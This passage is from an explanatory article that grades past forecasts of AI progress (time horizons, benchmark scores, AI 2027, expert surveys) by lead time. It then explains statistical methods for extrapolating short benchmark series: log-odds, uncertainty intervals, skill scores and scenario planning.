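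He gives two reasons for the misses. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also thought in percentage points rather than log-odds, so he underestimated how quickly low scores can rise. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

On 14 January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Extending the long-run trend from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours gave a little under 20 hours, and she raised her estimate in case the recent, faster pace continued. Claude Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. By March, she expected the longest horizon to exceed 100 hours by the end of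 the year.

GPT-6 Astra reached a horizon of about 40 hours in September, the top of her original range, with more than three months left. With METR's doubling time of 131 days, she would have forecast about 45 hours for the end of the year, so most of her error came from relying on the older, slower trend. Her revised forecast is harder to judge. Another doubling by the end of December would bring the horizon to about 80 hours, but the tasks have changed and the estimates are rough.

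She also expected the ECI to reach 169 by the end of 2026, by extending its recent growth of 15.5 points a year. Epoch AI's September trend line reaches 169.1 on 10 December. If the frontier is near that line, her ECI forecast was accurate, while her time-horizon forecast, made the same day about largely the same models, was poor. She had based the time-horizon forecast mostly on the older pace of growth rather than the recent one.

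Her qualitative forecasts were less clear-cut. She had predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. By summer she thought this prediction had been proved wrong, but *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, calls the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

In September 2025, Julian Schrittwieser forecast that models would be able to work a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. If he meant a 50% time horizon, the forecast came true about four months early.

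### Forecasts that were too fast

The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, is the best-documented forecast that predicted faster progress than occurred. For each quantity in the scenario, the AI Futures Project compares the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the actual pace at about 65% of the predicted one, and in August 2026 the project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. At 80%, an event that the scenario places 12 months ahead takes 15 months, and one 24 months ahead takes 30. The delay therefore grows in proportion to lead time, as it would if the forecast had the slope of the trend slightly wrong.

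The grade depends considerably on the measure. If every prediction counts equally, the median pace for 2025 was 84% rather than 65%. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the project's central trajectory, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on its published graph, which contained an error. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues thought AI's contribution to research speed was also ahead, by five months.

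One of the scenario's largest misses was among its shortest-range forecasts. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, about three months after publication. The score rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was similarly disappointed that August. He had thought it plausible that AI would have a 50% time horizon of eight hours by then, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. He now expected time horizons to double every 170 days.

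At that rate, the time horizon would have grown from GPT-5's level to eight hours in June 2026, but Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February. The corrected forecast was therefore about four months too late, after an original hope that was about six months too early. A reader had asked him at the time whether he was reading too much into a single model.

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* was sceptical. AI has since solved mathematics problems that generations of specialists had failed to solve, but in November 2026 no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its own employees on any task Epoch tested. The forecast period isn't over, but the forecast looks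 too early for most disciplines.

Todd found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He judged that someone who had assumed that whatever they promised within six months would take between six and 18 months "would have done pretty well". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics. He made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

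The record looks worse over a longer period. A commenter under *The case for AGI by 2030* notes that Elon Musk promised fully self-driving cars within about a year almost every year from 2015 to 2025. The same commenter complains that Amodei expected something like AGI in two to three years, then gave the same estimate 20 months later. A critic chose these examples, so they aren't a fair sample, but they show that forecasts can be careless even when they look only a few years ahead.

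### The record by lead time

| Lead time | Forecast | Expected | Outcome | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | *AI 2027*: SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too fast |
| up to 7 months | Greenblatt's fast case: 50% time horizon, August 2025 | 8 hours | 2.3 hours | Too fast |
| 8 months | LEAP experts: 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May | Too slow, almost certainly |
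| 9 months | Schrittwieser: eight-hour tasks | mid-2026 | February 2026 | Too slow |
| 11 months | Hypermind: MATH, June 2022 | 13% | 50% | Too slow |
| 11 months | Cotra: 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | about 40 hours by September | Too slow |
| 12 months | AI Digest: FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Close |
| 12 months | AI Digest: SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
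| 12 months | AI Digest: Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| 12 months | AI Digest: AI company revenue, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| 16 months | Todd: FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September | Too slow |
| 16 months | *AI 2027*: overall pace to August 2026 | 100% | 70% to 90% | Too fast |
| about 21 months | Anthropic: "powerful AI" | late 2026 or early 2027 | open | Probably too fast |
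| about 3 years | Superforecasters: Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% chance | July 2025 | Too slow |
| about 4 years | Hypermind: MATH, June 2025 | 52% | 50% by June 2022 | Too slow |
| about 30 years | AI researchers: famous open mathematics problem | 2054 | September 2026 | Too slow |

The errors in the table don't grow steadily with lead time. The three-month forecast for SWE-bench Verified missed by more than ten points, while the twelve-month forecast for FrontierMath missed by less than one. Differences between the forecasters and between the questions hide much of the effect of lead time. The long-range forecasts come mostly from general tournaments and surveys of researchers, while many of the short-range ones come from people who follow AI for a living.

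The longest forecasts also have a selection problem. In 2026 we can score a prediction for 2054 only if the event has already happened. Long forecasts that will prove right or too optimistic can't be scored yet. A table of dated forecasts made since 2021 will therefore contain long forecasts that were too slow and almost none that were too fast, however good the forecasters were. The Olympiad question avoids this problem because it had a fixed deadline, and the forecasters were too slow there as well.

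Percentage scores distort the comparison in the opposite direction. Along with his 32% for 2026, Todd forecast 97% on FrontierMath for 2030. The 2030 forecast will almost certainly look excellent when measured in points, because it can't be more than three points too low. But AI reached 94% more than three years before the forecast date. Comparing dates gives a fairer picture of the longer forecast because dates aren't capped at 100%.

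### The same question at different lead times

The Hypermind forecasters predicted AI's score on the MATH benchmark at several dates. They expected it to reach 52% in four years, but it nearly got there in the first year. Their one-year forecast was therefore far too low, and the timing error grew to about three years for the longest forecast.

Forecasts for FrontierMath can be compared over a much shorter period, because some participants in AI Digest's survey answered before OpenAI announced o3 and others afterwards. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that o3's score of 24% at the end of 2024 already exceeded the median earlier forecast for the end of 2025. Later participants gave much higher figures, and the final median of 40% was almost exactly right. A few weeks of lead time mattered more here than the error formula implies, because the first clear evidence of how well reasoning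 models did on hard mathematics appeared in those weeks.

In the same survey, LEAP's experts predicted an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and gave a 50% chance of it reaching eight hours by 2030. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by December means doubling about every seven months, close to METR's original trend, but going from 3.4 hours to eight by the start of 2030 means doubling only about every 29 months. The median expert thus expected the trend to continue for eight months and then slow to a quarter of its pace. The two medians may come from different people, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. A slowdown is possible, particularly if growth in computing power slows, but there was no evidence in METR's data that one would begin in 2027.

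Forecasts of when AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem did get closer to the actual date as it approached. The researchers had forecast 2054. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) then gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040, which is about 6% a year at a constant rate. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. In mid-2026, months before the solution, the 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median of December 2035. That question also requires an AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof after peer review, so it should resolve later than the others. Even so, forecasts improved much less than one might hope as the event drew near, perhaps because there was no chart of partial progress towards a famous proof that forecasters could extend.

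Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extrapolation works fairly well for tasks AI can already do to some extent, but fails for tasks it can't do at all, because scores of zero give no trend to extrapolate. He cites a 2016 table of important AI abilities that included neither programming nor mathematics. The longer the forecast, the more of the important abilities will be ones nobody is measuring yet.

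For such tasks Erdil prefers to reason from the resources a human brain needs. Ray Kurzweil did this in 1999, combining an estimate of the brain's computing power with Moore's law to predict human-level AI for 2029. After 27 years, that date looks far more reasonable than most people thought at the time. But the forecast is famous partly because it has held up, and one success doesn't validate the method.

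Accuracy in short-term forecasts is weak evidence of who is right about the long term. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risks. In AI Digest's survey, Epoch AI found that participants who expected machines to surpass people at everything by 2030 were about as accurate about 2025 as those who expected it later.

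### Shared errors and random errors

Averaging many forecasts removes only some kinds of error. Suppose each person's error is b + e, where b is the same for everyone and e varies randomly from person to person with variance σ². The expected squared error is

b² + σ² for one forecaster, and

b² + σ²/n for the average of n forecasters.

If b and σ are both one doubling of the time horizon, a single forecaster is typically off by 1.4 doublings. The average of 100 forecasters is typically off by 1.0, and adding another thousand forecasters would barely reduce that error.

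In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, so random errors were large. But both groups gave low probabilities to the four AI outcomes, so averaging their forecasts still produced low probabilities. AI Digest's participants made errors in both directions on benchmarks, which looks more like ordinary noise. Many of them had seen o3's results and extended the new trend. Their errors on revenue and public concern look more systematic. The AI Futures Project also calls its forecast of AI's public prominence its biggest error, so two groups that follow AI closely both expected the public to worry about it sooner than it did.

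Most of the misses for 2025 and 2026 happened because forecasters gave too much weight to the pace of progress before 2024 or expected a return to it. The errors on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon are therefore closer to one mistake than to three separate ones. The jump on MATH in 2022 was an earlier surprise that had nothing to do with reasoning models. Dozens of forecasts were too low, but perhaps only two or three independent surprises explain them, which is too few to calculate a reliable correction for pessimism.

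Forecasters' shared error can also change direction within months. During 2025, the AI Futures Project and Greenblatt moved their expected dates later because progress was slower than they had expected. Then, in the first three months of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, moved his median date for fully automated coding about a year and a half earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Someone who saw progress on MATH exceed expert forecasts in 2022, and so expected the same on later benchmarks, would have done well on FrontierMath and badly on SWE-bench Verified.

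## How to read a few months of data

Suppose the best score on a test of AI rises from 4% to 10% in six months. A straight line through the two scores adds one percentage point a month, which gives 13% after three more months and 28% after eighteen. In log-odds, the scale that stretches scores near 0% and 100%, the forecast is quite different. The odds of success went from 4:96 to 10:90, a factor of 2.67, and if they keep growing at that rate, then after τ months

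odds = (10/90) · 2.67^(τ/6).

| Lead time | Straight line | Straight line in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 13% | 15% |
| 6 months | 16% | 23% |
| 12 months | 22% | 44% |
| 18 months | 28% | 68% |

The two methods differ by about two points after three months and by forty after eighteen. Before choosing between them, a forecaster should rule out simpler mistakes that can matter just as much.

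### Name the exact quantity and who will settle it

"The best score" is too vague to forecast. A forecast could instead predict the highest score that the test's makers list on a given date for any publicly available model on the standard set-up. The set-up has to be specified because, on ARC-AGI-3, that choice alone made a 30-point difference.

AI Digest's survey for 2025 shows what can go wrong. According to Epoch AI, one question about OpenAI's own risk rating for persuasion could not be answered because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025. The final RE-Bench score came from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems, and Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better.

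A time horizon also has to be stated with a success rate. METR (2026) found that other reasonable ways of fitting its curve lower the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 35% but raise their 80% time horizons by up to 100%. Changing the fitting method could therefore make a forecast of the 50% horizon look too high and a forecast of the 80% horizon look too low.

The starting value has to be current, too. The survey first gave 2% as the best FrontierMath score, and o3 raised it to 24% within weeks. On SWE-bench Verified, some participants started from 55% when the best score was already 72%.

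### Check that the test, the set-up and the spending limit stayed the same

If the 4% system had one attempt at each question and the 10% system had three, there may have been no progress at all. With an independent 4% chance on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in three is

1 − 0.96³ ≈ 11.5%,

which is more than the whole rise. Real systems tend to fail the same questions repeatedly, so extra attempts usually help less than this.

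A model can use more computation by making more attempts or by working longer on each one. METR limits the time and the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), then checks afterwards whether the model had enough. A forecaster comparing two scores should look for both limits, because the same model may score higher when they are ten times larger.

The testing software also affects the results. When METR moved to new software, o3's time horizon on the same tasks fell from 94 minutes to 78. That drop is about a quarter of a doubling, or five weeks of progress at a doubling time of 131 days.

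### Find the floor and the ceiling

A test's real range is often narrower than 0% to 100%. Ho and colleagues point out that random guessing scores 25% on questions with four options, and that faulty questions can stop scores from reaching 100%. If g is the guessing score and c the ceiling, a raw score p becomes

p′ = (p − g) / (c − g).

Epoch AI used this correction for WeirdML. If guessing alone earns 2% in the example, half of the first score was luck, and the odds of real success grew much faster than they seemed to. The eighteen-month forecast in log-odds then rises from 68% to 88%. A ceiling of 90% has a much smaller effect, lowering the forecast from 68% to 64%. The floor matters more than the ceiling at low scores, but this reverses as scores rise.

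Forecasters sometimes forget that a benchmark has a maximum score. Epoch AI calculated that the highest possible average on RE-Bench was about 1.82, but some participants in the survey predicted higher scores.

### Choose a scale

A third way to extend the example is to assume that the percentage itself grows exponentially. It multiplied by 2.5 in six months, so the forecast is 16% after three more months, which is sensible, and 156% after eighteen, which is impossible. Log-odds are a better default for a score with a maximum, while the plain logarithm is a suitable default for task length or computing power, which have no fixed maximum.

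*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) provides some direct evidence for this. It back-tested six ways of forecasting test scores. One of them extended a straight line in Elo, a rating of general ability borrowed from chess, and converted the result to a score with an S-curve. This method is close to extending a straight line in log-odds. It performed competitively with the others, though that doesn't mean it clearly won.

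Log-odds can still mislead if the questions aren't spread evenly in difficulty, as Nguyen and Fithian found for METR's tasks. A forecaster looking three months ahead can mostly ignore the choice of scale, but at eighteen months it may be the largest assumption in the forecast, so the result is worth publishing on more than one scale.

### Fit a short and a long window

Suppose the example also has an older score of 2%, from a year before the 4%. In that case, the odds grew 5.4-fold over the full eighteen months, which is a slower rate than over the last six months.

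| Window | Forecast after 3 months | Forecast after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Last 6 months | 15% | 68% |
| Last 18 months | 13% | 38% |

A short window picks up a real change of pace sooner than a long one, but it is noisier because it averages over less data. Neither is right in general, and the difference between their forecasts is a useful rough measure of how much the forecast depends on the window.

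In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research compared three windows of METR's series. The doubling time was about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer history. The shortest window gave the best forecast for the following months, but a forecast from the latest data would have been poor in 2023, when the best models hardly improved for months after GPT-4.

### Allow for release dates

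The best score stays flat between releases, which affects both ends of a forecast. If the model that scored 4% came out five months before the six-month window began, the rise to 10% took eleven months, and the eighteen-month forecast in log-odds falls from 68% to 36%. Analysts can correct for this by measuring from release to release, or by drawing a line between successive records and reading off the value on each day, as Epoch AI did in one version of its back-test.

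The target date needs the same care. If new records arrive at random, once every two months on average, the chance of none in three months is

e^(−3/2) ≈ 22%.

A three-month forecast should therefore give about a one-in-five chance that the score will still be exactly 10%. Over eighteen months, the chance falls to about one in 8,000. Rumours and announced release dates can improve these estimates, and may help short-term forecasts more than another data point would.

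### Widen the interval with lead time

The forecast in log-odds adds τ/6 times the recent gain to the latest score. Write v0 and v1 for the error variances of the first and second scores. If those errors are independent, the forecast's error variance is

(τ/6)² · v0 + (1 + τ/6)² · v1.

On a 100-question test, the two scores are 4 and 10 correct answers. The variance of a score in log-odds is about 1/(n·p·(1 − p)), where n is the number of questions, so v0 is 0.26 and v1 is 0.11. A range of one standard error either way should contain the true value about two times in three. That range is 9% to 24% after three months and 22% to 94% after eighteen.

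The longer forecast is nearly worthless, even though the method is sound and the assumed pace never changes. The calculation somewhat overstates the error, because both systems answered the same questions and share some of their luck. A test with 1,000 questions would cut the standard error to about a third. Surprises after the forecast and any change of pace would add further error.

Published intervals can also omit sources of uncertainty. Including the uncertainty in human completion times made METR's intervals 14% wider, according to ErnestScribbler. That correction is modest, but such corrections usually widen the intervals.

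### Beyond a year, replace the line with scenarios

For forecasts beyond about a year, it is better to give a few different slopes, each with a probability, than a single line with a wide interval. A single line presents every slope as a small deviation from one best guess. The probabilities below, like the scores, are invented.

| Pace of growth in log-odds | Probability | Score after 3 months | Score after 18 months |
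|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to that of the earlier year | 30% | 12% | 24% |
| Stays at that of the last six months | 50% | 15% | 68% |
| Doubles | 20% | 23% | 98% |

The average forecast for eighteen months is a score of 61%, but none of the scenarios results in that score. The 70% chance that the score passes 50% is more useful.

Past changes in the trend give a rough base rate for future ones. The record of the Epoch Capabilities Index covers about four and a half years and contains one clear change of slope, in 2024. If such changes come at random at that rate, the chance of at least one within eighteen months is 28%. Counting the recent acceleration at Anthropic as a second change raises it to 49%. A 50% chance that the recent pace continues is therefore reasonable, if somewhat cautious. How to divide the other 50% between slower and faster progress is a matter of judgement.

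Different curves fitted to METR's data diverge in the same way. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, the straight line and the quadratic reach a time horizon of one month ten months apart, and a horizon of 125 years of human work more than two and a half years apart. The curve that levels off almost never reaches either. METR gives a more extreme example from the AI Futures Project's model, where changing one parameter can move the date of fully automated coding anywhere between 2028 and 2050. The parameter governs how the difficulty of successive doublings changes, and there is little data to estimate it from.

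### How long a change of slope stays hidden

Suppose METR's time horizon had been doubling every 196 days and then began to double every 131. After t months, the new trend is ahead of the old one by

t · (30.4/131 − 30.4/196) ≈ 0.08 · t doublings.

METR says a single time horizon could be off by about a factor of two in either direction. The two trends take about 13 months to get that far apart, so until then a single new model could easily fit either.

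Even this assumes the starting level is known exactly. If it comes from one equally uncertain measurement, and the two errors are independent, the difference is uncertain by √2 (about 1.4) doublings, and the wait grows to 18 months.

Models tested on the same tasks share some of their error, though, which shortens the wait. If METR's tasks are unusually easy for their length, both models get time horizons that are too long, but the difference is still about right. When a share ρ of the error variance is common to both, the uncertainty in the difference is √(2(1 − ρ)) doublings.

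| Share of error variance in common | Uncertainty in the difference | Time for the trends to separate by that much |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.4 doublings | 18 months |
| 50% | 1.0 doubling | 13 months |
| 75% | 0.7 doublings | 9 months |
| 90% | 0.45 doublings | 6 months |

METR says comparisons between models are only "a bit" more precise than single readings, so the first two rows are probably the more realistic. It also thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

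Errors no longer cancel if the tasks change. METR's January 2026 revision raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55%, or 0.63 doublings, which is as much as the two trends diverge in eight months. Errors near the top of the scale don't cancel either, because they affect only the strongest models.

Several new models are better evidence than one if their errors are partly independent. Larger changes also show up sooner. If the doubling time fell from 196 days to 89, the new trend would be one doubling ahead of the old one in a little over five months. Access to confidential data doesn't necessarily settle the question. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations.

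### Score the forecast against simple rules

A forecast three months ahead can be accurate because little happened. The usual safeguard is a skill score, which compares the forecast with one that assumes no change:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of the no-change forecast).

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, repeating the last value has a skill of 0, and anything worse has a negative skill. Suppose the test score in the example is 14% after three months. The no-change forecast missed by 4 points, the straight line by 1 and the log-odds line by 1.4, so the two lines have skills of 0.75 and 0.65. Even the higher skill required only extending a straight line, so neither is impressive. If the score after eighteen months is 55%, the straight line has a skill of 0.4 and the log-odds line 0.7, so the choice of method matters more over the longer period.

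*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of score to test how well language models predict the training of other models. The forecasters saw the first fifth of a training run and predicted the rest. The best reached a skill of 0.66 on smooth curves and 0.43 on noisy ones. When predicting the progress of a single AI research agent, they did no better than repeating the last value. A low skill score may therefore mean that the quantity is hard to predict, not that the forecaster is bad.

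The last value is a harder baseline to beat than a long-run average. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested 19 fixed models on questions from different years. Predicting next year's accuracy from the latest year cut the error by about a third, compared with averaging all past years. Over single months, every forecasting method they tried beat the last value. Their models didn't improve over time, so the exact figures don't carry over to the frontier, but the result is a good reason to include a simple trend line as a second baseline.

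Intervals need scoring too, and that takes time. Even if a forecaster's 80% intervals are perfectly calibrated, six or fewer of ten independent outcomes will fall inside them about 12% of the time. Ten forecasts that all depend on the same model release provide much less evidence than ten independent ones.

### Signs that a trend should be dropped

- Two or more new models in a row land above the 90% interval, or below it, on unchanged tasks. If the interval were right and the errors independent, two in a row above it would happen once in 400 times.
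- The best systems are close to the test's ceiling. The trend may well continue, but this test can no longer follow it.
- Developers change how they make progress, as when they began to train reasoning models, or the growth of computing power slows. A forecaster can abandon the old slope at once, even though fitting a new one takes several more releases. (Epoch AI required at least four or five data points before it fitted any curve.)
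- Scores on public questions pull away from scores on private ones, which may mean that models have seen the answers.
- The score keeps rising while success at the work it is supposed to represent doesn't.

One surprising model isn't on the list. It is a reason to widen the interval and wait for the next.

### Which decisions suit which forecasts

A forecast should look as far ahead as a decision takes to carry out or reverse. Choosing which model to subscribe to, how much human checking an agent needs, or when to rerun a safety test requires a forecast of a few months at most, and a mistake is easy to correct. Building a data centre, writing a law or choosing a degree commits people for years, so even a precise forecast for next quarter with a good track record is little help with those decisions.

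Test makers fall in between. METR says it mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one to two years, so it needs a forecast for the period when straight-line projections begin to diverge. If progress is faster than expected, the test saturates early, as METR's did.

For long commitments, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends preparing for several scenarios and agreeing in advance on observable triggers for rethinking the plan. Its examples include an AI completing several-week software projects on its own and AI automating more than half of AI research. It also warns that annual reviews may be too slow. At a doubling time of 131 days, the time horizon would grow almost sevenfold between reviews.

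Suppose a company wants to use an AI system once it scores 50% on the test in the example, and its security review takes fifteen months. Waiting for that score before starting the review would waste more than a year, but signing a large contract now would be a mistake in the slow scenario, which has a 30% chance. The company can begin the review now, which is cheap, and postpone the contract. Checking the score again after three months would probably reveal the fast scenario, in which it would be about 23%. The check couldn't distinguish the other two scenarios, because their scores of 12% and 15% differ by three questions in a hundred.
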